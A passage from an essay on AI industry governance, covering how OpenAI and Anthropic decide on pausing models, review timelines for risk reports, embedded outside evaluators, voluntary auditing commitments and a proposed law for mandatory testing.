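At both companies, the people who decide whether to wait also run the business. In August, OpenAI announced its pauses without naming who had ordered them. In November, it wrote that decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by a board committee, which leaves open how often this happens.

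At Anthropic, the board and the trust normally receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have approved it. When outsiders review a report, they get it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may act on its decision before they respond. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

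Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach. These employees know more than most outsiders, but they depend on the company for their salaries, and many presumably own part of it.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for an independent organisation, and are meant to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's independence. Under Amodei's proposal, as NDTV Profit describes it, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents, examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and publish their findings subject to limited restrictions.

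Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given this kind of access to six employees of METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a publication.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both commitments but objects that neither company provides the full employee-like access that was promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Even partial access could help with the problem of marginal risk. If evaluators at several companies could confirm that each was really carrying out its tests, a company that waited would have less reason to fear that its rivals were not waiting. To do this, the evaluators would need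 permission to share at least that much with competitors or the public.

The US government has asked for outside checks at more companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, AI companies promised to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know all the standards. An auditor that a company chooses and pays also has a reason to keep that company satisfied, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

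Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which thezvi reports they hope to form by early 2027. OpenAI wants international standards to cover when and how development should slow or stop. Common standards would reduce the disadvantage of waiting, but only if they also bound the companies most tempted to release without waiting.

The company still makes the final decision under all of these arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he proposes a law to slow development enough to manage the risks. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests under his proposal. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they considered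 the danger unacceptable.

thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and independent audits, but doubts that anyone could write the requirements for a report so that a determined company could not game them. A regulator with the power to block a release could at least reject a report that met the formal requirements and left the danger unresolved. It would also need its own experts and access to the model, because otherwise it would have to rely on the company's account of the evidence.
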